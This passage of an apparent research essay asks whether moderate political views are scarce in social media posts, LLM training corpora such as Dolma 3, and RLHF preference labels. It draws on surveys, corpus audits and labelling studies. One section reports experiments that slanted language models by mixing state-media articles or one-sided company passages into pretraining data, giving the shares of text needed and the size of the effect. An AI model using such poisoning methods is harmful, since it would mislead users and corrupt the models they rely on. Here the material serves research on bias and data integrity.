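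Pew surveyed more than 10,000 people, enough to compare groups within each party. Among Republicans, 83% of those who called themselves moderate or liberal rarely or never posted, compared with 68% of conservatives. Among Democrats, the figures were 77% for moderates and conservatives and 56% for liberals. In both parties, the group nearer the centre was about half as likely to post at least sometimes. Respondents chose these labels themselves, so "moderate" may be a poor guide to their views on abortion or taxes.

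Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, instead measured the centre by how people feel about the parties. He used the American National Election Studies, which survey large, representative samples of US citizens and ask them to rate each party on a thermometer from cold to warm. The gap between the two ratings is a common measure of *affective polarization*, or partisan hostility. On both Facebook and Twitter/X, people with a wider gap posted more about politics, and those with ambivalent feelings posted least. People posted less overall in 2024 than in 2020, but posting rose more steeply with hostility, especially on Twitter/X.

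This is another sense of "moderate". A person can detest one party and still want a compromise on most issues, and a person who rates both parties at 50 may not think about them much. Still, two quite different measures show the same tendency.

Törnberg also estimated the partisan balance of posts by giving more weight to people who said they posted more often. In 2020, Democratic voters had an advantage of about 45 points among posts on Twitter. By 2024, Republican voters had a modest lead, a swing of around 50 points, while the user base still leaned slightly Democratic. Democrats kept visiting but largely stopped posting. The national vote moved by only about six points between the two elections, so anyone who used the site's posts to follow public opinion would have seen a large shift that mostly reflected changes in who was posting. Pew surveys from 2023 and 2025 show that X's users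 also went from leaning Democratic to leaning Republican, according to Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized, reflecting a hyper-partisan America*.

These surveys rely on people's own reports of how often they post, but Pew has also counted tweets. infoDOCKET's *National Politics on Twitter* (2019) describes how Pew collected tweets from June 2018 to June 2019 from a random sample of American adults with public accounts. The legal news service Courthouse News reported that 6% of users wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics, which is about 42 times as many per person as everyone else wrote.

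Pew Research Center later used a broader definition of politics and classed a third of all tweets by American adults from May 2020 to May 2021 as political. It again found that a minority of users wrote the vast majority of these tweets. People aged 50 and over were about a quarter of users but wrote 78% of political tweets.

In their preprint *The Tip of the Iceberg*, Lisa Oswald and four other social scientists call this imbalance the production–consumption gap. They argue that both citizens and researchers draw wrong conclusions about the public from the few who write. People can misjudge how varied opinion is as well as which way the majority leans, according to the summary in Iyer's *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media* (2025). Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel make a similar argument in their review article *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*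 (2024; abstract in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users*). They argue that the norms people see on social media tend to be more extreme than those offline, which gives users false ideas of what others think.

### What unequal posting does to the text

Participation inequality alone doesn't produce a false picture. If the 6% of prolific users held the same mix of opinions as everyone else, their tweets would represent the public quite well. What matters is whether the number of posts people write varies with the positions they hold. For the share of moderates, the error is exactly

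share in the text − share in the population = Cov(posts, M) / average posts per person,

where M is 1 for a moderate and 0 for anyone else, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if moderates post less than average. If it is zero, the text has the right share of moderates no matter how few people write most of it.

The table applies this to the invented public from the first section, with a quarter in each camp and half in the middle. It assumes that people who post give their real opinion. The last row uses the shares of people in Pew's 2020 survey who posted at least sometimes: 44% of liberal Democrats, 32% of conservative Republicans and about 20% of those in between.

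| Posts per head (left : middle : right) | Left | Middle | Right | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.71 |
| 4 : 1 : 4 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.89 |
| 6 : 1 : 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| 44 : 20 : 32 | 38% | 34% | 28% | −0.10 | 0.80 |

At both 4:1:4 and 6:1:2, the middle makes up half of the public but writes only a fifth of the text. The average shifts only at 6:1:2, because the left writes three times as much as the right.

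The Pew row shows a milder distortion, with the middle at about a third. This may understate the problem. Pew's figures don't separate how much each group writes, so the row gives equal weight to everyone who posts at least sometimes, though those with strong views may post more often. The row also combines all platforms, and a single site can tilt much further, as Twitter did towards Democrats in 2020.

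### Fear or lack of interest?

Moderates could be missing from political threads because they are afraid of the reaction or because they would rather talk about something else. The thread looks the same in both cases, but moderates who are afraid may still express their opinions where it is safer, as with the anonymous upvotes that Zhao and colleagues studied on Reddit. Those who aren't interested leave little evidence of their political opinions anywhere.

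If fear were the main reason, moderates should report more self-censorship than people with strong views. In the best-known American study, which is the subject of Washington University in St. Louis' *Free speech?*, James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland found that about 40% of Americans censor themselves, and that moderates and people with very strong ideological views were equally likely to do so. Education made more of a difference, with 27% of people without a high school diploma holding back, compared with 45% of those with at least some college education. A 2020 poll by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and YouGov found that self-censorship rose from left to right. According to The Forward's *Most Americans are now self-censoring*, 52% of liberals, 64% of moderates and 77% of conservatives said that the political climate kept them from saying things they believed.

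Both surveys ask about speech in general, so they could miss a fear that is specific to social media. The most direct support for the hypothesis comes from Alycia Burnett, Devin Knighton and Chris Wilson of Brigham Young University, who asked over 1,000 Americans about social media. BYU's *Social media conversations are driven by those on the margins* reports that people who called themselves strong liberals or strong conservatives censored themselves least. Those who chose a label in the middle did so more, and worried about losing friends and being taken for a member of one camp or the other.

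But the researchers also grouped the same people by the policies they favoured, using a Pew typology, and found no significant difference in self-censorship between the groups. A modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of this size split into several groups, and the typology isn't a simple scale from extreme to moderate. Even so, the result is a problem for the hypothesis, which concerns people's positions on issues. Calling oneself a moderate may partly be a way of staying out of political fights, which would help explain why people who do so also avoid those fights online.

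Pew's 2020 survey asked people who rarely or never posted for their reasons. About a third said a major reason was that others might use their posts against them, and about a third said they didn't want to be attacked for their views. Roughly a fifth said they had nothing to add, and a similar share said they didn't follow these issues closely. Fear was the more common reason overall, but moderates weren't especially likely to give it. Among Republicans who seldom posted, conservatives were more likely than moderates and liberals to say they didn't want to be attacked. Among Democrats, moderates and conservatives were more likely than liberals to say they had nothing to add or weren't paying attention.

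Other evidence ties the political middle to low interest. Deseret News' *Politics is actually a lot more moderate* describes one group in Pew's typology, the "Stressed Sideliners", who combine a mix of liberal and conservative views with low political engagement. *Freedom of Expression in Interpersonal Interactions* cites the political scientists Yanna Krupnikov and John Barry Ryan, who argue that the important divide in America is between a deeply involved minority and a majority that isn't involved. In Morning Consult's *Who is posting on social media 2025*, political independents tied with the youngest adults as the least likely of ten groups to post daily on their favourite platform, at 18%. That question covered posts on any subject, so fear of political arguments is an unlikely explanation for the low figure. Independents aren't necessarily moderates, though, and many reliably vote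 for one party.

Some people have left social media altogether. Törnberg found that between 2020 and 2024, the share who use no social media rose by about 12 percentage points among Americans aged 65 and over and by about 7 points among those under 30. A survey of users can't show whether these people were put off by hostility or had just lost the habit.

### An experiment on Reddit

Hostility seems to keep some people who are interested in politics quiet. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, recruited 520 Americans through advertisements on Reddit and randomly assigned them to six private forums. Over four weeks, the researchers started discussions of 20 political issues and surveyed the participants weekly. This let them study silent members, who are missing from research that only collects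 posts. In all, 331 people wrote 5,819 comments, and one person wrote 114 of them.

Participants who never commented were more likely to see the group as toxic, polarized and disrespectful, which fits Sarkar and Hadfield's idea that heated discussion drives people away. Among those who commented at least once, however, people who saw the group this way tended to write more. The model doesn't predict this, because in it a more heated partner leads everyone to tone down what they say, including people with extreme views. The finding suggests that some people enjoy heated arguments, but it doesn't refute the model, because it concerns the number of comments rather than their intensity.

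Active participants also commented more if they saw a wider gap between their own views and the group's. The spiral of silence would predict the opposite. The participants were mostly liberal, so a person far from a liberal group's view could be a moderate or a conservative. The result is therefore not clear evidence that strong dissenters speak up while moderates stay quiet, although Oswald and colleagues point to earlier research along those lines.

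The experiment also tried to change who commented. In two of the forums, participants earned $2 for each day on which they wrote a serious comment, and this spread the comments more evenly among them. In two others, reminders to stay civil made no difference. The comments were already so polite that the reminders could improve little, and moderators who removed hostile comments might have had more effect. If people stayed silent only out of fear, a small payment should do little to change that, but it should work on people who could comment and don't think it worth the trouble. Even with the payment, the comments were still quite unevenly distributed, and how much people commented still depended on political interest, being male and a general habit of commenting online.

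Lack of interest seems to explain better than fear why moderates in particular post less, while fear keeps people of all views quiet. This changes how to interpret the hypothesis more than what it predicts about text, because people near the centre are underrepresented among political posters in the United States whatever the reason. But when a poll finds half of the public in the middle, some of those people may have no firm opinion that an online thread could leave out.

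### Outside the United States

*The Tip of the Iceberg* reports that a small minority writes most political content across platforms and cultures. In Britain, the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) traces discussion of mass deportations on X back to a handful of fringe far-right accounts in November 2024. The idea then spread to right-wing politicians such as Rupert Lowe and reached mainstream debate through members of Reform UK. The researchers caution that social media data can't establish that the accounts caused the change in debate. The Free Speech Center notes studies that found self-censorship also rising in Germany and Sweden.

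Evidence that a few accounts are loud, or that people hold back, doesn't show that the missing people are moderates. Pew's survey, Törnberg's study and the Brigham Young study do compare moderates with others, but only in the United States. Their findings may not carry over to countries with many parties, where a voter can dislike one party intensely, like three others and belong to a centrist party with loud supporters of its own. In the Netherlands, the difference between a person's feeling-thermometer ratings of two parties wouldn't identify moderates, and anyone repeating Törnberg's analysis there would first have to decide who counts as a moderate.

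## Does web text used for training contain too few moderate views?

Most of the evidence in the previous section comes from X, Facebook and Reddit. Language models learn mainly from other kinds of web pages, and before training starts, developers discard most of the pages they collect. Any shortage of moderates on social media could therefore be smaller, larger or absent in the training data. Researchers have counted left-leaning and right-leaning documents in several training corpora, but the most detailed count groups moderate documents with non-political ones, such as sports reports and programming tutorials, so it doesn't show how many are moderate.

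### What the corpora contain

The companies behind the most popular chatbots don't disclose exactly what data they train their models on, so researchers study open training datasets. One of the best documented is Dolma 3, which the US-based Allen Institute for AI assembled for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the dataset's composition in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

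| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% |
| Computer code | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with their original formulas | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% |

Common Crawl is a foundation that regularly downloads a large part of the public web. Dolma 3 has no separate source for social media. An earlier version had one, as well as one for news, according to *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026). For the previous model, OLMo 2, the developers took only academic, mathematical and encyclopedic text from that version, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Other developers have kept social media. Falcon2, for example, was trained mostly on a corpus called RefinedWeb, but also on text from Reddit.

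The contents of the web pages themselves are harder to describe. FineWeb, another large open corpus, comes entirely from Common Crawl, and Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Organize the Web* that its creators offer no summary of its contents. Wettig and colleagues built classifiers that sort pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. In a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens, they found about 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones. They combined comment sections and discussion forums into a single format because the language model that labelled their examples had trouble distinguishing them.

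Two other studies give a rough idea of how much web text comes from news outlets and how many pages have comments. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used web addresses to estimate that 94 of the most visited American news outlets supplied at least 1.3% of the documents in Dolma 3. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl download.

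Few of those comments reach a model. When Graf and colleagues ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, comment text survived on about 0.13% of all crawled pages. The share in a finished corpus is higher because the filters remove most pages of every kind. About 12% of pages with comments passed the rule-based and English-language filters, compared with 15% of the whole pool of pages behind Dolma 3. If the later steps treat both groups alike, roughly 2% of the web pages in the finished corpus include comments, and much of the text on those pages is the article above the comments.

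The people whose silence the previous section described therefore write a small part of the text, even when forums are included. Newspapers, companies, universities and advocacy groups write much of the rest. Their employees don't drop a subject because a thread has turned nasty, but other pressures affect what they publish. An advocacy group usually exists to promote one side of an issue, and newspaper editors may find two opposed columnists more interesting than one undecided columnist. Moderate views could be scarce in such text even if no moderates were afraid to speak.

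### How processing could change the balance

Dolma 3 began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, very short or long pages and text in other languages, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then scored each page for quality and decided how often to use it. None of these steps selects pages by political opinion, but each could affect the balance of opinions.

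*Deduplication* removes exact copies and near-copies. Exact copies alone made up 67% of the documents that had passed the rules. If an activist group posts the same statement on 500 websites, the training data may keep only one copy. This corrects for repetition but not for participation inequality, because 500 different angry posts by one person all stay in the data. Deduplication may also weaken a source of accurate information about the public, since many newspapers print the same news-agency report of an opinion poll and these can be reduced to a single copy.

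Toxicity filters remove hostile or abusive text. In Sarkar and Hadfield's model of online debate, people with extreme opinions speak most intensely, so such a filter should bring the remaining text closer to the centre. But filters usually keep or discard whole pages. If a filter discards a thread because of three abusive comments, it also discards polite replies from the moderates who joined in. It would also keep a calmly written extremist essay. The main steps that *Olmo 3* describes for web pages include a blocklist for adult sites and spam but no classifier for hostile language, so any shift towards the centre from toxicity filtering may be largely absent from Dolma 3.

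*Quality filters* probably have a larger effect. Dolma 3 uses a small classifier trained to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary web pages. The good examples were mostly conversations with AI assistants and answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations of complicated subjects, so pages score highly if they resemble helpful explanations. This should favour people who are used to writing explanations, many of them well educated, and pages that set out several sides of a question. It should count against a one-line comment that abortion "depends on the circumstances", even though that is the most common answer in Gallup's poll.

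The score also affects how many times a page appears in the training data. In one example in *Olmo 3*, the developers discard the lowest-scoring 40% of pages on a topic and repeat the top 5% seven times. OLMo 2's developers kept only the top 10% of their web pages and used each one once. Either method can greatly increase the weight of an encyclopedia-style article on immigration relative to a forum thread on the same subject.

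Wettig and colleagues measured how two quality filters change the mix of topics and formats. One of them, FineWeb-Edu, selects pages by their educational value. When the researchers copied only its mix of topics and formats, without judging individual pages, they kept up to 84% of the filter's improvement on standard tests. Much of the filter's benefit therefore comes from the kinds of pages it selects. They did not test whether it also changes the balance of opinion within a topic, which is what matters for moderates. Dolma 3 also gives science and software a far larger share than they have on the web. This reduces the share of politics in the corpus but does not necessarily change who is represented in the political text that remains.

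### Counting left and right

The fullest political audit of these corpora is by Ceron and colleagues, who revised it in 2026. They took random samples from the pretraining data of three model families, Olmo 3, Falcon2 and the older Pythia, leaving out code and mathematics sections. They could also examine later training data for Olmo 3 only, because its developers published the instruction and preference data as well as Dolmino 3, a smaller, more selective corpus for the end of pretraining. The samples contain about 1.4 million English documents.

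Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, each labelled every document left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one label was left and the other right, Gemma's counted.

| Data | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
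| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 instruction data | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

On average, 5.4% of the documents in the four pretraining corpora took a side, compared with 2.46% in the two later datasets. The later datasets contain less political text, but that text leans further left.

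The classifiers make many mistakes, and they miss left-leaning text more often than right-leaning text. Ceron and colleagues tested them on 2,923 news articles that people had rated for political slant. The classifiers identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table suggests. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. That error rate can't apply to the web as a whole, because the classifiers would then have labelled far more than 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right. Still, these errors suggest that the left and right columns include some balanced political writing. A second test used 145 documents from an earlier Dolma corpus that clearly favoured one side. The classifiers identified 81% of the left-leaning documents and 89% of the right-leaning ones. This test included no neutral documents,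 so it doesn't measure how often the classifiers mistake them for partisan ones.

The researchers also checked the result against the known leanings of news outlets. Of the Dolma 3 documents from outlets with a known leaning, 84.6% came from left-leaning outlets. But by the study's definition, 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so a corpus that drew equally from every outlet would show nearly the same imbalance. The documents also differ somewhat in subject. Left-leaning documents often discuss minority rights and renewable energy, while right-leaning ones often discuss taxes, guns and Christianity. The ratio on any one question may therefore be quite different from the ratio for all political text.

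To compare the data with the models, Ceron and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to decide whether documents supported or opposed each of eight policies, such as expanding environmental protection or restricting migration. They calculated the stance of a dataset as

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. In RefinedWeb, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives a stance of 0.59. On restricting migration, 234 were in favour and 280 against, which gives −0.09.

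Researchers measured the models' stances with 239 statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. Each model responded to every statement 2,160 times, in different wordings and with different instructions. Across the eight policies, the models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. The correlation was 0.92 for the Olmo 3 base model and its training data, Dolma 3. It was only 0.66 for Pythia, too uncertain to rule out no relationship, because many of Pythia's answers were unusable.

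These correlations are high, but each is based on only eight policies. The pretraining corpora's stances also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so it is difficult to tell which data shaped a model. For example, if Olmo 3 correlates at 0.92 with Dolma 3, and Dolma 3 correlates at 0.96 with RefinedWeb, then Olmo 3 must correlate at 0.76 or more with RefinedWeb, a corpus built for a different model. Something else that all these models and corpora share could also produce the same pattern. The results also concern the opinions the models express, not their estimates of public opinion.

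The similarity between corpora suggests that filtering rarely changes which side is ahead. Dolma 3 went through more filtering than The Pile or RefinedWeb, yet its documents leaned the same way as theirs on all eight policies. But the strength of the lean sometimes differed a lot. On free-market economic policy, stances in The Pile and RefinedWeb were about twice as strong as those in one or both of the Dolma corpora.

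### Where the moderates are in this count

Ceron and colleagues call a document neutral if it has no political content or has some but doesn't clearly lean left or right. About 95% of the pretraining documents fall into this class, which includes centrist essays, balanced news reports, recipes and any partisan text the classifiers missed. The researchers acknowledge that centrism is a political position, but they didn't give it a separate class because they wanted to study left and right, and because even experts find it hard to tell neutral political text from nonpolitical text.

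They also sorted 30,000 neutral documents from the six datasets by topic and found that most were not about politics. The largest groups were casual conversation, programming and arithmetic. One group of 658 documents, or 2.2%, was about government and elections. Even if all of these expressed moderate opinions, there would be only about half as many of them as left-leaning and right-leaning documents. But many probably just report who won an election, and moderate writing on abortion or housing may be in other groups, so the count gives a sense of scale but is not an estimate of how many documents are moderate.

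The stance formula also leaves out documents in the middle. A corpus with 200 documents in favour of restricting migration and 100 against has a stance of 0.33, whether it also contains 5,000 documents in between or none. A model could learn very different pictures of the public from these two corpora, even though their stance and left-to-right ratio would be the same.

The study reports how many documents supported and opposed each policy but not how many discussed it without taking a side. Adding that number would be a first improvement and need almost no new work, because GPT-5.4 mini recorded separately whether each document discussed the policy and whether it took a position. The number would distinguish documents that discuss a policy without taking a side from unrelated ones, such as recipes. But an essay that argues for more work visas and stricter border checks could still receive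 the same label as a news report that quotes both parties.

A full audit would have to measure both texts and writers. For the texts, readers or a well-tested classifier could place every document that discusses an issue on a seven-policy scale like Broockman's, with a separate label for news reports and other documents without an opinion. The auditors could then compare the distribution with a survey that offered the same seven policies. The samples needn't be enormous. Ceron and colleagues found 514 documents for or against restricting migration in RefinedWeb alone, and a share calculated from that many documents has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

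This would show whether moderate *views* are scarce in the text, but not whether moderate *people* wrote less. To test that, researchers could survey a representative sample, ask for permission to collect respondents' public writing, and match it to their survey answers, as Joseph and colleagues did with tweets. They could then run the writing through the processing steps for a corpus like Dolma 3 and see whose words remain. At each step, the formula from the previous section gives the error in the share of moderates, using each person's remaining word count instead of their number of posts.

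Suppose that moderates make up 50% of the people surveyed, write 34% of the political text and account for 40% of the text left after filtering. Unequal writing has then lowered their share by 16 percentage points, and filtering has raised it by 6. Without the survey, an auditor would see only the 40% and could not tell whether the problem came from the writers or the filters.

Such a study would need a large sample with many heavy writers, because most people write little or nothing about politics in public. People who reveal their anonymous accounts to researchers may also be unusually comfortable sharing their opinions, which is a serious flaw when the study is about people who keep their views to themselves. Researchers also can't survey an advocacy group or a newspaper in the same way, although text from these organizations may affect the model more than everyone's comments combined.

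### Does changing the text change the model?

A shortage of moderate views in training text can do harm only if the balance of that text influences the model. Two groups of researchers have tested for this influence by adding text with a known slant.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese government had written or selected with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus that also comes from Common Crawl. About 1.64% of the Chinese documents, or 3.1 million, shared long passages with the articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so other sites had spread most of the copied text.

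The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and little Chinese in its original training data. They trained separate copies on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from similar dates, or random Chinese web pages. After the usual instruction tuning in English, they asked each copy 144 questions about Chinese politics and compared its answers with those of a model without the extra pretraining.

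All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to the government, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. After 64,000, when asked whether China is an autocracy, it called the country a democracy. The copy trained on 64,000 random web pages still called China an autocracy. The effect also appeared in other languages, especially those that share characters with Chinese.

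The 80% is the share of comparisons that the retrained model won, so it doesn't show how far a typical answer moved. The articles were also concentrated at the end of pretraining, in a language the model hardly knew, so there was little other text to offset them. The researchers looked for signs of the same influence in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% when the questions weren't about China. Training on state media would explain this, but so would learning from ordinary Chinese writers who think well of their government.

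Graf and colleagues trained small models (65 million to 1.3 billion parameters) from scratch on web pages from Dolma 3. They mixed in short passages that always favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, then tested whether the model assigned a higher probability to statements in favour of that company than to the same statements about its rival. The table shows how often the largest model did so.

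| Share of one-sided text | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

One token in 100,000 was enough to move the base model by 11 percentage points, but a hundred times as much text less than doubled the effect. So little text can matter because few web pages compare Boeing with Airbus, so the added passages may have been a large part of the model's training text on that question. By contrast, both sides have written at length about abortion and immigration, and a few thousand more documents would probably change little. For moderates, the important number is their share of the text on a given issue, however small that issue is in the corpus.

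Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the Chinese experiment, a strong effect remained after instruction tuning. The tuning was in English and most of the questions were in Chinese, which may have preserved what the model had learned. In both experiments, the researchers measured which side a model favoured and did not ask it to estimate public opinion.

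Both experiments added loud voices, but the hypothesis is about missing ones. State censorship involves both, since it spreads official text and prevents critics from publishing. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary by Waight and colleagues for general readers, explains that when a country bans critical reporting, the text available for training may be less critical. Across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, they found that models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free. This pattern is consistent with an effect of missing criticism, but added praise could also explain it.

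Some developers already treat enforced silence as a problem with their data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language text for a multilingual model, because Russian law suppresses every view except the state's on some topics. Filtering makes the official view less dominant, but it can't restore what Russians were afraid to write. American moderates are free to publish and leave at least some text behind, so researchers could test the hypothesis directly. They could make two copies of a corpus, remove half of the moderate documents about immigration from one and an equal amount of other text on immigration from the other, train a model on each copy, and ask both models what share of the public holds each view.

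## Do the labels used in preference training lose moderate views?

Someone who would never post about abortion may still compare two answers about it when paid by the hour, so preference labels could bring back opinions that are scarce in web text. Whether they do depends more on which answers labellers are given to compare and how the training algorithm turns their choices into model behaviour than on labellers' willingness to share their views.

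### Who does the labelling

The first widely known RLHF projects relied on small, unusual groups of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares five of these projects. In one Anthropic project, 28 people in the United States supplied more than 80% of the feedback. An OpenAI project had 40 labellers. Of the 19 who answered questions about themselves, 17 had a university degree, and slightly more lived in each of Bangladesh and the Philippines than in the United States. The comparison covers age, gender, ethnicity, education and country, but not politics.

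Kirk and colleagues built the PRISM dataset to include more kinds of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. Participants chose what to talk about, though the researchers asked for some conversations to be about personal values or a controversial subject. Up to four of 21 language models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", with no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The sample was still 65% white, 59% university-educated and 51% non-religious, and 42% came from the United States or Britain.

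PRISM links each rating to the rater's age, religion, education and other traits, but not to their political affiliation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired 3,603 labellers in five countries to build a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which they describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They balanced part of the dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by political views. Neither design guarantees that moderates are fairly represented, because a sample can have the right number of women and young people and still have too few moderates.

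Some preference labels come from unpaid users. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer, presumably to train later reward models. The users who choose to answer may be as unrepresentative as people who post online. Some researchers save money by taking preferences from Reddit instead of paying workers. Those preferences come from people who chose to join a forum, although Zhao and colleagues found that members hold back less when voting than when posting.

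### How labelling projects treat disagreement

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes projects by what the labels are for. In the "extension" model, labellers stand in for the designers, who look for people likely to judge as they would. In the "evidence" model, labellers provide something the designers lack, such as expert knowledge or the views of a community, as in a poll. A developer who tests labellers against "gold-standard" answers is using the extension model.

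Such tests can remove dissenters quickly if the test questions are political. Suppose labellers must match the designers' answers on at least 8 of 10 questions. Someone who shares the designers' judgement 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, while someone who shares it 70% of the time has a 38% chance. If the pool began with equal numbers of both, about 71% of those who passed would be the first kind. Many test questions probably concern facts or instructions instead, which would weaken the effect.

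Other checks favour education or agreement with experts. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how Anthropic researchers picked people with strong writing skills but still found that labellers agreed only 63% of the time. Another project relied on a "super group" of labellers who often agreed with experts. Zhang and colleagues tested whether labellers were paying attention and read the reasons they gave for their choices. These checks let people pass whatever their opinions are.

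Disagreement can survive these checks and still disappear when developers combine the labels. In PRISM and in Anthropic's best-known public dataset, only one person judged each prompt, so disagreement between labellers appears only as different choices on similar prompts. If several people judge the same pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, some of the disagreement is lost before training begins. For example, if 60% of the public prefers one of two answers, a majority of five labellers drawn from that public will choose it 68% of the time.

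Ties are a particular problem for moderates. Someone in the middle may find a left-wing and a right-wing answer on immigration equally poor. If the form has only two choices, that person has to guess, and if it allows ties, the developer can easily discard the comparison. Neither form records that the person wanted a third answer. PRISM's slider at least preserves equal ratings, and Kirk and colleagues treat scores that differ by five points or less as ties when they rank the models.

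### Judgements made by models

Language models now make many of these judgements. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers according to written principles. The leading developers don't disclose what share of their labels come from models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that a pattern in the judging model's own answers can enter the labels and pass to the model that learns from them. The judging model learned from web text, so a shortage of moderate views there could affect the labels even if every human labeller were a moderate.

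*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write preference data from the Integrated Values Survey, which interviewed representative samples in 92 countries. The models turned the answers of 2,000 respondents in 20 of those countries into about 500,000 examples, each with a question, an answer the respondent should prefer and an answer with a contrasting stance. The survey's organizers chose whom to interview, so people who never post online are represented too.

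The conversion loses some information. A classifier could identify which of five countries people came from in 89% of cases using their survey answers, but in only 78% using the generated examples. Agarwal and colleagues also found that respondents within a country differed from one another about as much in the examples as in the survey. This is reassuring, but similar overall variety doesn't guarantee that the conversion preserved middle answers.

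### Would a labeller hide an opinion?

In Noelle-Neumann's theory, people keep quiet because they fear isolation, but a labeller who works alone has no group to be isolated from. Payment also gives people a reason to answer questions that don't interest them, and lack of interest seems to be the main reason moderates post less. Labels should therefore leave out fewer moderates than forum threads do.

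But labellers do have a client, and a project that drops people for wrong answers gives the rest a reason to guess what that client wants. Labellers who think AI companies like cautious, even-handed answers may mark those as better whatever their own view. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that preference falsification could affect PRISM, because participants may not report honestly which models they prefer. They give the non-political example of a participant who might rate an offensive model highly because it is more interesting to talk to.

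*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides experimental evidence that changes to the interface and other interventions can bring people's choices closer to the pattern that a training method assumes. Its tasks involved sequences of decisions, so it doesn't show that labellers hide political opinions, and there seems to be no direct test of that. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to judge the same political answers twice, once under the usual checks and once with a promise that no choice could lose them work.

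Another problem with paying labellers is that people with no opinion also answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labellers often make up a preference on the spot. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers biased the results instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

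Inattentive people may post little in a forum, but in a labelling project they produce as many labels as anyone else. Filtering them out by looking for inconsistent choices could also remove some moderates, because a moderate who finds two partisan answers about equally good may choose one today and the other tomorrow.

### From labels to a model's answers

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

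p = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

The difference between the scores is therefore

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's if 60% of labellers prefer A, and 0.04 higher if 51% do. Nothing is lost at this stage, because the percentages can be calculated from the scores.

RLHF then trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show what follows from this. If training works perfectly, the probability of each answer is proportional to

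starting probability × e^(r/β),

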